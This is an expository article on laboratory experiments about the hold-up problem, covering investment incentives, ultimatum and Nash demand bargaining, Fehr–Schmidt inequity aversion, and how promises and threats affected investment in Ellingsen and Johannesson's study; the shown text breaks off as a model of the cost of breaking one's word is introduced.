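# Laboratory experiments on hold-up, fairness and investment

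## The hold-up problem and what self-interest predicts

The hold-up problem is underinvestment that arises because a partner can capture the proceeds of an investment once its cost is sunk and cannot be recovered. It affects relationship-specific investments, which create value only if the investor goes on to deal with one particular partner. People who foresee the later bargaining may decide not to invest, and both sides then lose a gain they could have shared. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied the problem in laboratory experiments in which students play for real money, and have compared the students' behavior with what would happen if everyone cared only about their own earnings.

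Suppose a customer asks a workshop to make a part for one of the customer's machines. The workshop first has to buy a mould for €60,000. The parts then cost almost nothing to make and are worth €100,000 to the customer, so the job yields €40,000. But no other firm uses the part, and the mould has no scrap value. If the two sides settle the price only after the workshop has bought the mould, the customer can offer €50,000. The workshop would lose €10,000 by accepting, but €60,000 by refusing. An owner who foresees this turns down the job.

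Signing a contract before investing sometimes solves the problem, but often the contract has to be incomplete. The two sides may be unable to describe the part before anyone has designed it, or the investment may be visible to both but impossible to prove in court. Once one side has paid for the investment, they still have to bargain over whatever the contract leaves out.

Oliver Williamson (1971) and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) wrote the early analyses of the hold-up problem. Paul Grout (1984) formalised the idea in a model of employment contracts, where the problem might involve a worker who learns skills that only one firm can use. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) gave a more general model in which two parties each invest and then negotiate. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, recounts this history and sets out the Grossman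 and Hart model, which most early experiments followed.

### How an even split cuts investment

Call the amount invested I, the cost of each unit c, and the proceeds R(I). More investment always brings in more, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The proceeds are the gross surplus. What remains after subtracting the cost, R(I) − cI, is the net surplus. For the two parties taken together it pays to go on investing until the last unit brings in just what it costs. Writing R′(I) for the marginal return, the amount that one more unit adds to the proceeds, the efficient investment satisfies

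R′(I) = c.

Now let the investor pay the whole cost, and let the two divide the proceeds evenly afterwards. An even split is the standard prediction for two equally strong bargainers, because by then the cost is gone whatever happens and the whole of R(I) depends on their agreement. The investor's own earnings are ½R(I) − cI, and these are highest where

½R′(I) = c.

The investor bears the full cost of each unit of investment but receives only half of the return, and so invests too little. In Grossman and Hart's version, both parties invest, and both invest too little for the same reason.

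Suppose an investment of I produces proceeds of R(I) = 20√I, and each unit invested costs 1. The net surplus is largest when the marginal return, 10/√I, equals 1, which happens at an investment of 100. Proceeds are then 200 and the net surplus is 100. If the proceeds are split evenly, the investor receives only half the marginal return and so invests until 5/√I equals 1, at an investment of 25. Proceeds are then 100 and the net surplus is 75, a quarter less than the maximum.

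An investment of 25 leaves the investor with 50 − 25 = 25 and the partner with 50, while an investment of 100 would leave the investor with nothing and the partner with 100. The partner's extra 50 would more than cover the investor's lost 25, but once the money is spent a selfish partner has no reason to hand any of it over. In this example, an investor who expects a share s of the proceeds invests 100s², so someone who expects four fifths invests 64 and someone who expects nothing invests nothing.

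The result also depends on what the two are splitting. If they first repay the investor's cost and then halve the remainder, the investor earns half of the net surplus, which is highest at the efficient investment of 100. A partner who could be relied on to divide the net surplus this way would therefore remove the hold-up problem without a contract.

### A game solved from its last move

Most of the recent experiments replace the continuous choice with a yes-or-no one. The version that appears most often below is from Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). One player, the investor, decides whether to spend 60 Swedish kronor, about 8 US dollars at the time. If the investor does, the other player, the proposer, suggests how to divide 100 kronor between them, and the investor accepts or rejects the division. If the investor rejects it, the proposer gets nothing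 and the investor loses the 60 kronor. The two play once and anonymously, so neither has a reputation to protect.

| What happens | Investor's earnings | Proposer's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0 | 0 |
| Investor gets 80, proposer 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Investor gets 60, proposer 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Investor gets 50, proposer 50 | −10 | 50 |
| Investor gets 1, proposer 99 | −59 | 99 |
| Investor rejects the division | −60 | 0 |

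Backward induction means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player will choose what is then best for them. The investor moves last, by accepting or rejecting the proposer's offer. Accepting 1 krona leaves the investor at −59 and rejecting it leaves them at −60, so a self-interested investor accepts any positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers 1 krona at most. The investor foresees that offer and does not invest, because 0 is better than −59. Both players end with nothing, although an investment would have given them 40 to share.

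Other patterns of play are stable in a weaker sense. Suppose the investor plans to reject anything below 80 and the proposer plans to offer 80. Neither can do better by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It fails the stricter test of backward induction because a self-interested investor would not carry out the threat to reject an offer of, say, 50, since that would mean giving up 50. Economists call an equilibrium that passes this test subgame perfect, and in this game the only such outcome is no investment.

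The prediction rests on several assumptions, which the experiments relax separately. One is that the players care only about their own money. If they do not, an investor may reject a stingy offer out of resentment, and a proposer may prefer not to make one.

The self-interest prediction also assumes that each player knows the other cares only about money. A selfish proposer who merely suspects that the investor would reject 1 krona has reason to offer more. An investor who cares only about money may invest if enough proposers are fair. If fair proposers offer 80 kronor and all the others offer next to nothing, the investor's expected return is about 80 kronor times the chance of meeting a fair one. This covers the cost of 60 kronor only if the chance is at least about three in four.

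Finally, a proposer can write "I will give you 80" before the investment, but the promise is not binding. A selfish proposer loses nothing by breaking it, and an investor who knows this ignores the message. On these assumptions, messages do not change the prediction. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment, about a third of investors paid the 60 even when nobody could send a message.

### The bargaining games

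The second half of that game is an ultimatum game: one player proposes a division, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Werner Güth and two colleagues ran the first experiment on it around 1980, using money that neither player had to earn. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers tend to offer 40 to 50 per cent, that responders almost always accept such offers, and that acceptance quickly approaches zero as offers fall below 20 per cent.

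In the Nash demand game, which John Nash introduced in 1953, two players simultaneously state demands and receive them only if they add up to no more than the total. The best reply to a demand of 80 out of 100 is 20, and the best reply to a demand of 30 is 70. Any division of the full total is therefore an equilibrium, and each player has to guess which one the other has in mind. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) ran a hold-up experiment with this kind of bargaining. They found that players who could not communicate often failed to coordinate, and that those who did agree mostly settled on divisions that looked fair.

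That multiplicity of equilibria undermines the prediction of no investment. If both players expect the investor to demand 80 and the trading partner to demand 20, investing is rational for someone who cares only about money. Ellingsen and Robles (2000) proved that every level of investment is consistent with subgame perfect play under Nash demands, but only the lowest level is when the trading partner makes an ultimatum offer. The prediction of no investment in the 60/100 game therefore depends heavily on the rule that only the partner makes an offer.

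The investor is in a still weaker position in the trust game, because they cannot refuse the division the partner chooses. In the best-known version, by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe (1995), the investor sends part of a sum of money, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient returns as much or as little as they like. Self-interested recipients would return nothing, so investors who expected this would send nothing. In practice, many investors send a large part of their money and many recipients send something back. Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

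### Two meanings of an equal split

In a plain ultimatum game, neither player has paid for the money, so an equal split is the natural division. Once one player has paid to create the money, there are at least two natural divisions. A 50:50 split divides the gross surplus equally, but the investor loses 10 and the proposer gains 50. An 80:20 split divides the net surplus equally, and both gain 20. A proposer who offers 50 can sincerely think of it as half, even though the investor has lost money by cooperating.

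This ambiguity can prevent agreement even when both people want to be fair, for example if the investor expects 80 and the proposer thinks 50 is generous. It also gives selfish people an excuse, because, as Yang points out, they can adopt whichever standard of fairness pays them better. Of the two standards, only dividing the net surplus makes investing worthwhile here, so an investor who is certain of meeting a fair-minded partner should still keep the 60 if that partner would divide the gross surplus.

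### A utility function for people who dislike inequality

To compare behaviour with something other than pure self-interest, experimenters most often use a model from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). It assumes inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either less or more than the other player. With x_i for a player's own earnings and x_j for the other player's, the first player's utility is

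U_i = x_i − α_i · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

A player who is behind loses α for every unit of the gap, and a player who is ahead loses β for every unit. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so α is no smaller than β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. For a selfish player, both are zero.

When someone who is ahead gives away a dollar, the gap narrows by two dollars, so a person with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping the dollar and giving it away. People with a higher β share until the two payoffs are equal. Someone who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25, while a person with α = 1 would do so only if the other player lost at least $2.

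Fehr and Schmidt derived a rough distribution of these parameters from existing ultimatum experiments. They inferred α from how often people rejected offers of a given size, and β from how much proposers offered.

| Parameter | Value | Share of people | Behaviour in a plain ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0 | 30% | accepts any positive offer |
| | 0.5 | 30% | insists on at least 1/4 |
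| | 1 | 30% | insists on at least 1/3 |
| | 4 | 10% | insists on at least 4/9 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0 | 30% | offers 1/3 |
| | 0.25 | 30% | offers 4/9 |
| | 0.6 | 40% | offers 1/2 |

Even the entirely selfish proposers in the table offer a third, because they do not know whom they face and a lower offer is too likely to be rejected.

Ellingsen and Johannesson applied the model to the hold-up game by counting earnings after the investor's cost. A proposer with β above 0.5 then offers 80, which divides the net surplus equally. Accepting an offer x leaves the investor behind by 160 − 2x, while rejecting it leaves the investor behind by 60, because the proposer gets nothing and the investor has lost the stake. Accepting gives the investor at least as much utility as rejecting whenever x is at least 100α/(1 + 2α), so the investor accepts any such offer. This threshold rises with α but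 never reaches 50. Even an investor who detests inequality will accept half of the gross surplus, because rejecting it would leave the same gap and cost the investor 50 kronor.

An investor's own resentment of unfair treatment can push offers up towards 50, but never to the 60 needed to break even. To expect to break even, the investor must believe that enough proposers dislike being ahead. Ellingsen and Johannesson show that investment can occur in equilibrium only if the share of wholly selfish proposers is no more than (100 − 60)/(100 + 60), or one quarter. Fehr and Schmidt put that share at 30 per cent. With that share, inequity aversion explains generous offers after an investment but leaves unclear why anyone invests, which Ellingsen and Johannesson acknowledge as an open question. They suspect some investors enjoyed playing or made mistakes.

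Fehr and Schmidt called their own test of the distribution crude. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 40 articles that had estimated the model and found an average α of about 0.47 and an average β of about 0.33. The 1999 table implies averages of 0.85 and roughly 0.32, so its β is close to the pooled estimate but its α looks too high. Nunnari and Pozzi also report that researchers still do not agree on how the two parameters vary from person to person, and the hold-up prediction depends on this variation.

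Nearly all the hold-up experiments used students. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews studies in which between 29 and 58 per cent of students behaved selfishly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of people in broad samples of the population. If anything, one would expect students to show more hold-up than the general public.

### What 26 experiments found

Yang's survey covers 26 experimental studies published between 1993 and 2020. It sorts them by whether one or both players invest and by who proposes the division. When both players can propose, as in the Nash demand game or bargaining with alternating offers, bargaining power is roughly balanced. When only one can propose, that player has most of the power, or all of it if the other cannot refuse.

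In Steven Hackett's 1993 and 1994 experiments, the earliest in the survey, both players invested and then exchanged offers. Most later designs have a single investor. In the most common recent design, used in the 60/100 game, one player decides whether to invest, the other proposes a split, and the investor can reject it. Having a single investor makes the results easier to interpret. When both players invest, each can exploit the other and each has something to lose, so a low offer might reflect greed or caution. With one investor, only the proposer is tempted to take too much.

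Yang found hold-up in all of these studies, but less of it than self-interest predicts. Some proposers took everything, and many investors kept their money. On average, though, investment lay between the self-interested prediction and the efficient level, and most proposers offered something when they could have offered nothing. Players who had invested more also tended to end up with more, which should not happen among self-interested bargainers because they ignore sunk costs.

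Yang compares the results qualitatively because the designs differ too much to pool into a single estimate. The self-interested prediction is also firmer for some designs than for others. For bargaining by Nash demands, Yang takes it to be an even split of the gross surplus, but Ellingsen and Robles show that any investment level is consistent with self-interest under those rules. High investment is therefore weaker evidence of fairness there than it is before an ultimatum.

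Yang attributes the gap between prediction and behaviour mainly to social preferences, meaning that people care about others' earnings as well as their own. Models that include these preferences fit the data better than models of pure self-interest. Some researchers have fitted models of inequity aversion, and others have fitted models of reciprocity, the willingness to reward kind behaviour and punish unkind behaviour even when doing so lowers one's own earnings. Yang thinks nobody has yet established which of these motives explains the behaviour.

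## Bargaining in which both sides make demands: Hackett and later experiments

Hackett (1993), in *Incomplete Contracting*, tested the standard theory's implication that once two people have sunk their investments, the shares they agree on should not depend on how much each invested. In the experiment, both players invested and both could propose a division.

Students played the roles of a buyer and a seller planning to improve a product. Each session ran for ten rounds. Before every round, a computer formed new anonymous pairs and randomly assigned the roles, which kept players from building a reputation. Each round had five steps.

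1. Both players invest at the same time. The buyer pays to raise the probability that the improvement has a high value, and the seller pays to raise the probability that it is cheap to produce. The cost rises with the square of the probability they choose.
2. The computer draws the value V and the production cost C, and both players learn them.
3. Each player decides whether to bargain over V − C. If either declines, the buyer keeps V and the seller pays C.
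4. If both want to bargain, they take turns proposing a split. Each rejection carries a risk of about 10 per cent that the bargaining ends there, which again leaves V with the buyer and C with the seller.
5. Either player can veto the improvement, which sets V and C to zero. The investments stay spent.

In sessions where the two sides had equal reason to invest, V was $5 or $3 and C was $2.50 or $0.50, so a pair had between $0.50 and $4.50 to divide.

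Without the veto, a buyer could refuse to bargain, keep V and leave the seller to pay C. A seller with a veto will use it if the buyer refuses to bargain, because earning zero is better than paying C. The buyer would then lose V, so buyers have a reason to share. In the last five rounds of fourteen such sessions, 27 of 270 pairs failed to agree, and the seller vetoed the improvement in 26 of them.

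If both players are self-interested, bargaining should lead to a nearly even split. A player who rejects an offer has a 90 per cent chance of making the next one. If p is the share that a proposer can expect, the other player will accept 0.9p, so 1 − p = 0.9p and p is about 0.53. Each player therefore gets roughly half of the return on their own investment. With a squared cost function, marginal cost is proportional to the probability bought, so a player who receives half of the return buys half of the efficient probability.

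### Larger investors received larger shares

Hackett strongly rejected the hypothesis that shares are independent of sunk investment. Yang reports that the most frequent agreement was an even split, but the other agreements tended to favour whoever had invested more. In some sessions, one side had almost all of the incentive to invest. When that side was the seller, buyers paid about 2 per cent of the total investment cost and received about 42 per cent of the proceeds. When it was the buyer, buyers paid about 98 per cent and received about 60 per cent. The computer had assigned the roles at random, so it is hard to attribute the gap to big investors also being tougher bargainers.

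When both sides had equal incentives and could see each other's investments, this line fitted the agreements best:

buyer's share of the proceeds = 0.36 + 0.33 × buyer's share of the investment cost.

A buyer who had paid none of the cost could expect 36 per cent of the proceeds, and a buyer who had paid all of it could expect 69 per cent. These shares are close to a weighted average of an even split, with a weight of two thirds, and a split in proportion to cost, with a weight of one third. The larger investor therefore received a larger share, but the increase was much smaller than under a proportional rule.

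Hackett (1994), in *Is Relational Exchange Possible in the Absence of Reputations and Repeated Contact?*, then varied whether players could see each other's investments and how costly it was to delay agreement. Shares rose with investments when players could see them. When they could not, the slope of the line above fell to about zero, and 63 per cent of agreements were even splits, compared with 25 per cent when investments were visible. Players knew their own investments in either case, so a private determination to recover one's costs cannot fully explain why shares rose with investments, and the partner also has to see the investment.

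Players invested eight to ten percentage points more when their partner could observe the investment. The link between investment and shares explains why. In the equal-incentive sessions, one more percentage point of probability added 2 cents to the expected proceeds. Under a fixed even split, the player who paid for that point would get 1 cent. If shares follow the fitted line, that player also gets a larger share of the whole proceeds, which is worth about another 0.8 cents when both players have bought a 70 per cent probability. The partner loses that 0.8 cents but has the same incentive to invest, so both invest more and the pair earns more in total.

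Hackett concluded that the link overcame part of the underinvestment, even between anonymous strangers. But visibility does not always help, as Yang reports that hiding the investment can increase it when a single investor faces a high cost.

Players were slow to agree, rejecting about three quarters of first offers, compared with about 15 per cent in a similar bargaining experiment with no investment stage. They may have disagreed over whether an even or a proportional split was fair, and settled in between. Or each may have had a smallest share they would accept without feeling cheated, and rejected offers to convince the other player of it. Both explanations fit the data. A third explanation, that players equalised their earnings after costs, does not fit, because differences in net earnings shrank but did not disappear.

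### When one side can walk away

Three later experiments, which Yang summarises, kept the alternating offers but had only one investor, and varied what the players would get without a deal. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001) varied the investor's amount, and Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) varied the partner's. The third experiment was by Oosterbeek, Sonnemans and van Velzen (2003). In all three, players knew they had at most ten rounds of offers. In some treatments a player could also end the bargaining by taking an outside option, a payment available only to someone who leaves.

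In the example where an investment of I creates proceeds of 20√I, theory predicts that self-interested bargainers will divide the proceeds evenly unless one of them could do better by leaving. With no outside options, the investor puts in 25. If the partner could leave and collect 90, the partner must receive at least 90, and the investor keeps everything above that amount as long as the proceeds are below 180. Because the partner receives a fixed 90 in that range, the investor earns the full return on each extra unit of investment and so invests 81, where the proceeds reach 180.

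The opposite happens if the investor can leave with a fixed amount. An investor who could collect 60 by leaving does best to invest nothing and take the 60. Half of the proceeds would exceed 60 only if the investor put in more than 36, and the investor would then earn less than 24 after paying for the investment.

The 2001 experiment supported part of this. When players could leave, investment fell as the investor's outside option rose. When they could not leave, and the investor received the same amount only if there was no deal, investment rose with that amount. On average, agreements came close to "split the difference", a rule that gives each player their no-trade payment plus half of whatever remains. With proceeds of 100 and a no-trade payment of 20 for the investor and nothing for the partner, the investor would get 60.

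The prediction about the partner's outside option did much worse. Investment stayed roughly constant as that option varied in the 2003 and 2004 experiments. Where it did change, it changed in the opposite direction from the prediction. Yang reports more opportunism and lower investment when the partner's option was high enough to matter, and less severe hold-up when it was low.

In the 2003 experiment, most of the partner's first proposals gave the investor less than half of the proceeds, but players who invested more tended to receive more, as in Hackett's sessions. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that people in bargaining experiments exploit their position less than theory predicts. If bargainers respond only weakly to outside options, changing those options does little to restore investment.

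### Why talk can help selfish players

When both players state their demands at the same time, as in the Nash demand game, any division of the full total is stable. With a cost of 60 and proceeds of 100, investing is profitable if the players settle on 80 for the investor, but not if they settle on 50. Disagreement can also be stable, because if each player expects the other to demand the full 100, neither gains by asking for less.

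A message can give the players the shared expectation they need. Suppose the partner writes "I will take 20" before the investment, and the investor believes it, pays the 60 and demands 80. In the Nash demand game, the partner has a selfish reason to keep the promise, because any demand above 20 would push the total over 100 and leave the partner with nothing. If the partner instead makes an ultimatum offer, the partner can earn more by breaking the promise.

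| The investor believes "I will take 20" and invests | Partner keeps the promise | Partner tries to take more |
|---|---|---|
| Both state demands; the investor demands 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Partner makes an ultimatum offer to a selfish investor | 20 | up to 99 |

In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this. Without messages, few investors paid the cost, and in some cases the two demands exceeded the total. In other treatments, one of the two players could send a free-form message. The partner's message arrived before the investment decision, and the investor's arrived together with it. With messages, investment rose and far fewer pairs failed to agree.

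Yang compares this with the version in which the partner makes an ultimatum offer, and finds that messages raised investment by more in the Nash demand game. One would expect this if messages work partly by coordinating demands. Still, some investors who could send a message kept their money. In a draft from February 2000, Ellingsen and Johannesson described communication as necessary and sufficient for coordinating on efficient outcomes under symmetric bargaining. In the article they published in 2004, they claimed only that messages from one side facilitate coordination, "but not perfectly".

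Coordination among selfish players cannot explain all the results. A selfish partner who writes the message should claim nearly 40, which leaves the investor just enough to make investing worthwhile, while a selfish investor who writes it should claim nearly everything, so each should do better when writing the message. In the experiment, investors did at least as well when the partner wrote the message as when they wrote it themselves, a result that Ellingsen and Johannesson call perhaps surprising.

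Theorists have reached a very different answer by asking which stable outcomes would survive in a large population whose members mostly repeat what has worked and occasionally make mistakes. In that model the investment always takes place, but if it is a yes-or-no choice, almost all the surplus goes to the partner. The students in Stockholm mostly settled on divisions that looked fair instead. It seems most likely that the messages helped players make compatible demands, and that ideas of fairness determined which demands they made.

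Fairness also caused some of the failures. Players most often divided the net surplus equally, but some demanded half of the gross surplus, which sometimes prevented agreement. Suppose that every partner is fair-minded, but some want half of the 100. An investor who demands 80 gets nothing from those partners, and so breaks even only if at least three partners in four would divide the net surplus equally. Demanding 50 always leads to agreement but loses 10. So if one partner in three wanted half of the gross surplus, investors would lose money on average, even though no partner was selfish.

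### Several ideas of a fair share

Players have more ways to disagree when both invest and one earns a higher return. Gantner, Güth and Königstein (2001), whose experiment Yang describes, paired players whose investments had different returns. The two chose how much to invest, and the proceeds were the sum of what their investments produced. Each person then bargained under two sets of rules, against different partners.

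Participants wrote down a demand and the smallest amount they would accept before they knew whether they would be proposer or responder. In the ultimatum game, the proposer received their demand if what remained was at least the responder's minimum. In the Nash demand game, both received their demands if the demands added up to no more than the total, and they lost whatever neither had claimed. If the demands exceeded the total, the experimenters compared the two minimum amounts, so the pair had a second chance of a deal.

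Most players invested efficiently, though a few invested little or nothing. This was a much better result than Ellingsen and Johannesson found in their Nash demand game without messages. The second chance may have helped by making an incompatible demand less risky, and each player could also use their own investment to justify a demand. Players who contributed a larger share of the input claimed a larger share. Self-interest explained their decisions poorly.

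The researchers identified three standards of equity among the players whose decisions could count as equitable. Players could disagree about whether to divide the proceeds before or after costs, whether the more productive partner should invest more, and whether shares should be proportional to contributions.

A hypothetical example shows how much such standards can differ. Player A invests 10 and each unit produces 4. Player B invests 20 and each unit produces 1.5. The proceeds are 40 + 30 = 70, and the total cost is 30.

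| Rule for dividing the 70 | A receives | B receives | A's gain after cost | B's gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the proceeds | 35 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Equal gains after cost | 30 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| In proportion to money invested | 23.3 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| In proportion to what each investment produced | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

Each of these rules leaves both players better off than if they had not invested, and someone could defend any of them in good faith. But A does best under the last rule and B under the third. If each demands what their favourite rule gives them, the demands add up to 86.7 and both get nothing.

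There is good evidence that people lean towards the rule that pays them best. Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) studied ultimatum bargaining over money that both players had produced. Proposers who had produced less than half offered an equal split, while those who had produced more than half made offers between an equal split and a proportional one. Responders' ratings of fairness shifted in the same way, but they generally accepted both kinds of division and rejected only offers that violated both standards. This suggests that a clash of standards is fairly harmless, because people recognise the other side's standard as legitimate even when they prefer their own.

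Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options*, found greater losses. Their players also bargained by ultimatum, but would receive different amounts if they failed to agree. Three equity rules accounted for 43 per cent of all offers. The same person used different rules on different occasions, and proposers tended to pick whichever gave them the highest payoff. Responders also tended to favour rules that benefited them, and the frequent rejections that followed wasted a lot of money. In a hold-up game, an investor who foresees such rejections has a reason not to invest even if everyone cares about fairness.

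In *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, Merkel and Vanberg (2019) had groups of three divide money that they had produced in an earlier task. When everyone had to agree, all proposals and agreements were mixtures of an equal and a proportional split, as Hackett had found with two players. The pattern largely persisted under majority rule, where two members could outvote the third, which the experimenters had not predicted.

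How the money comes about also matters. Karagözoğlu concludes in the survey *Bargaining games with joint production* (2012) that judgments of fairness influence bargaining more strongly when production involves randomness. In *Bargaining over a jointly produced pie*, Takeuchi, Veszteg and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of expressing the proceeds. Significantly more pairs agreed on proportional shares when the proceeds were expressed as proportional to the players' inputs. When they were expressed as an additive constant, agreements were closer to the Nash bargaining solution, which is an even split for two players in equal positions.

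## Promises and threats before an ultimatum: Ellingsen and Johannesson

Messages can help selfish players coordinate their demands in the Nash demand game, but an ultimatum leaves no demands to coordinate. If messages sent before an ultimatum raise investment, some players must be giving up money to keep their word, or expecting others to do so.

Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* with the game introduced earlier. An investor can spend 60 kronor to create 100, and the proposer then offers a division.

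### Three versions of one game

The players were undergraduates in business and economics at the Stockholm School of Economics. They sat in two rooms, and students who drew the same number formed an anonymous pair. Investors marked a form to show whether they would spend the 60 kronor. The experimenters carried the forms to the other room, the proposers wrote down a division of the 100 kronor, and the investors then ticked "accept" or "reject". Each student played only one round, so they could not learn from experience how others behave.

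In 40 pairs, nobody could send a message. In 33 pairs, the investor could write one, which reached the proposer together with the investment decision. In the remaining 30 pairs, the proposer could write one, and the investor read it before deciding. The players could write whatever they liked, and the experimenters gave no hints. Most players still saw that proposers could use the message to make a promise and investors could use it to threaten to reject an offer.

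| | No messages | Investor writes | Proposer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Pairs in which the investor paid | 14 (35%) | 21 (64%) | 16 (53%) |
| Mean offer to the investor, in kronor | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| Mean profit of those who invested, in kronor | −12.86 | −6.43 | +8.75 |

Self-interested players are predicted not to invest in any of the three columns. Some players invested even without messages, although they lost money on average.

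Investment was significantly higher than with no messages when the investor wrote (p = 0.015) but not when the proposer wrote (p = 0.125). Offers were significantly higher than with no messages when the proposer wrote (p = 0.017) but not when the investor did (p = 0.125). Investors earned significantly more with a message from the proposer than with no messages (p = 0.033) or with a message of their own (p = 0.048). The difference in investors' earnings is the only significant one between the two kinds of message.

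Four of the nine comparisons are significant, but none would remain so after a strict correction for running nine tests. The general pattern, in which messages help and the proposer's messages help investors most, is more believable than any single result.

The investment rate also leaves out part of the messages' effect. A pair that invests and agrees gains 40 kronor between them, while a pair that invests and then disagrees loses 60. The average gain across all pairs, including those that never invested, was 6.5 kronor without messages, 13.3 when the investor wrote and 18 when the proposer wrote. Investors who could write invested more often, but they rejected four offers, compared with one when the proposer wrote.

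### What proposers offered

Without messages, the most common offer was 80, which four of the 14 proposers made. In ordinary ultimatum games, at least in Western countries, hardly anyone offers more than half. An offer of 80 splits the net surplus equally, which makes sense only for someone who takes the investor's cost into account. But five of the 14 offered 20 or less. Investors rejected the three lowest offers, two of 10 kronor and one of nothing.

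When investors could send messages, proposers offered 60 and 80 six times each. An offer of 60 just repays the investor, and Ellingsen and Johannesson calculate that it was close to the best offer for a selfish proposer, given how often investors rejected lower offers. The share of offers of 70 or more hardly changed, but very low offers became rarer. So the messages seem mainly to have made stingy proposers more careful.

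When proposers could write messages, half of the offers were for 80, and all but one of the rest were for at least 60. The investor rejected the exception, an offer of 20. Yang writes that almost half of the proposers in this experiment chose to divide the net surplus equally. That is right for the version in which proposers wrote the messages, but across all three versions it was 18 of 51.

### Ten promises kept, four threats abandoned

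Seventeen of the 30 proposers who could send a written message made an explicit promise, twelve of them to offer 80 and five to offer 70. Ten of these promises led to an investment, and all ten proposers kept their promises.

The other six investors in this version invested after messages without an explicit promise, and they did much worse. The promises guaranteed the first ten investors an average of 77 kronor, so the offers to the other six can have averaged no more than 58. On average, the investors who received promises gained at least 17 kronor and the other six lost at least 5. The positive profit in the last column of the table therefore came entirely from pairs in which the proposer had made an explicit promise.

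Investors do not seem to have foreseen this. Ten of the 17 who received a promise invested, compared with six of the 13 who received none, a small difference in a sample of this size. Proposers would probably have kept their promises to the other seven, judging by the ten cases in which the investor did invest.

Nine of the 21 investors who wrote a message and invested explicitly threatened to reject any offer below the amount they suggested. Four of the nine received offers of at least that amount, and five received less. Only one of those five carried out the threat, by rejecting an offer of 50. Another had threatened to reject anything under 80 but accepted 30.

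If players were equally likely to honour promises and threats that were challenged, the chance that all four lapses fell among the five threats would be only about four in a thousand. Honouring a threat cost about as much as honouring a promise. An investor who rejects an offer of 50 kronor gives up 50, while a proposer who keeps a promise of 80 when an offer of 33 would have been accepted gives up 47. So people probably did not keep promises only because promises were cheaper to keep.

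A referee suggested another explanation to Ellingsen and Johannesson, that readers might be able to tell a sincere message from a bluff by its wording or handwriting. In that case investors would respond only to honest promises, and proposers would mostly challenge empty threats, even if promises and threats were equally sincere overall. Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people can judge brief notes from strangers so well, and they found little difference between the messages that attracted investment and those that did not. They accept that only a different experiment could settle the question.

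### The smallest offer an investor accepts

Ellingsen and Johannesson then looked for a model that could produce this pattern. They began with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, in which α measures the dislike of earning less than the other player and β the dislike of earning more, and applied it to earnings after subtracting the investor's cost.

Let F be the investor's cost, G the proceeds and x the amount offered to the investor. Accepting leaves the investor behind by G + F − 2x, and rejecting leaves them behind by F, so accepting is at least as good as rejecting when

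x − F − α(G + F − 2x) ≥ −F − αF.

Collecting the terms in x gives x(1 + 2α) ≥ αG. The lowest offer that the investor accepts is therefore

x_min = αG / (1 + 2α).

The cost F drops out of the formula because a larger cost puts the investor further behind by the same amount whether the investor accepts or rejects.

Giving away one more krona narrows the gap by two, so it changes the proposer's utility by 2β − 1. A proposer with β above one half therefore offers (G + F)/2, or 80 kronor, even if the investor would accept less. If β is below one half, each krona given away lowers the proposer's utility, so the proposer never offers more than is needed to be sure of acceptance.

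One might expect an investor who hates unfair treatment to be able to extract enough from such a proposer. The difficulty is that this investor wants a much better deal before paying the 60 than after paying it. Before the investment, the alternative is to keep the money and be level with the proposer, which is worth zero. Investing for a certain offer x is then worthwhile only if

x ≥ (F + α(F + G)) / (1 + 2α).

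| α | Lowest offer accepted after investing | Lowest certain offer worth investing for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 70 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 44.4 | 77.8 |

A stronger dislike of being behind raises both numbers, but the second is always well above the first. That dislike alone therefore cannot sustain investment, so the investor has to expect some proposers to have β above one half.

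How many such proposers are needed follows from a short argument. Take the investor with the highest α among those who invest. A selfish proposer has no reason to offer more than this person's x_min, because everyone who invests would accept that amount. An offer of x_min leaves this investor no better off than rejecting, which is worth −60(1 + α). The best that any other proposer will offer is 80, which is worth 20. If b is the share of selfish proposers, investing pays only if

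20(1 − b) − 60(1 + α)b ≥ 0, which means b ≤ 1/(4 + 3α).

This equals the earlier limit of one quarter when α is 0 and falls to one seventh when α is 1, so people who mind being cheated are the most reluctant to invest.

The condition is generous because it assumes that everyone who is not selfish offers 80 kronor. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, only the 40 per cent of people with β = 0.6 would offer that much, and the rest would offer at most 44.4 kronor. The average offer is then at most 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 44.4, or 58.7 kronor, so even an investor who cares only about money should refuse to invest.

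### Adding a cost of breaking one's word

So far messages have no effect in the model, because they don't change what people earn or care about. Ellingsen and Johannesson add one parameter, l, the psychological loss a person suffers from acting against their own promise or threat. They leave this loss out of the comparison of earnings, assuming that people judge equality by money alone.

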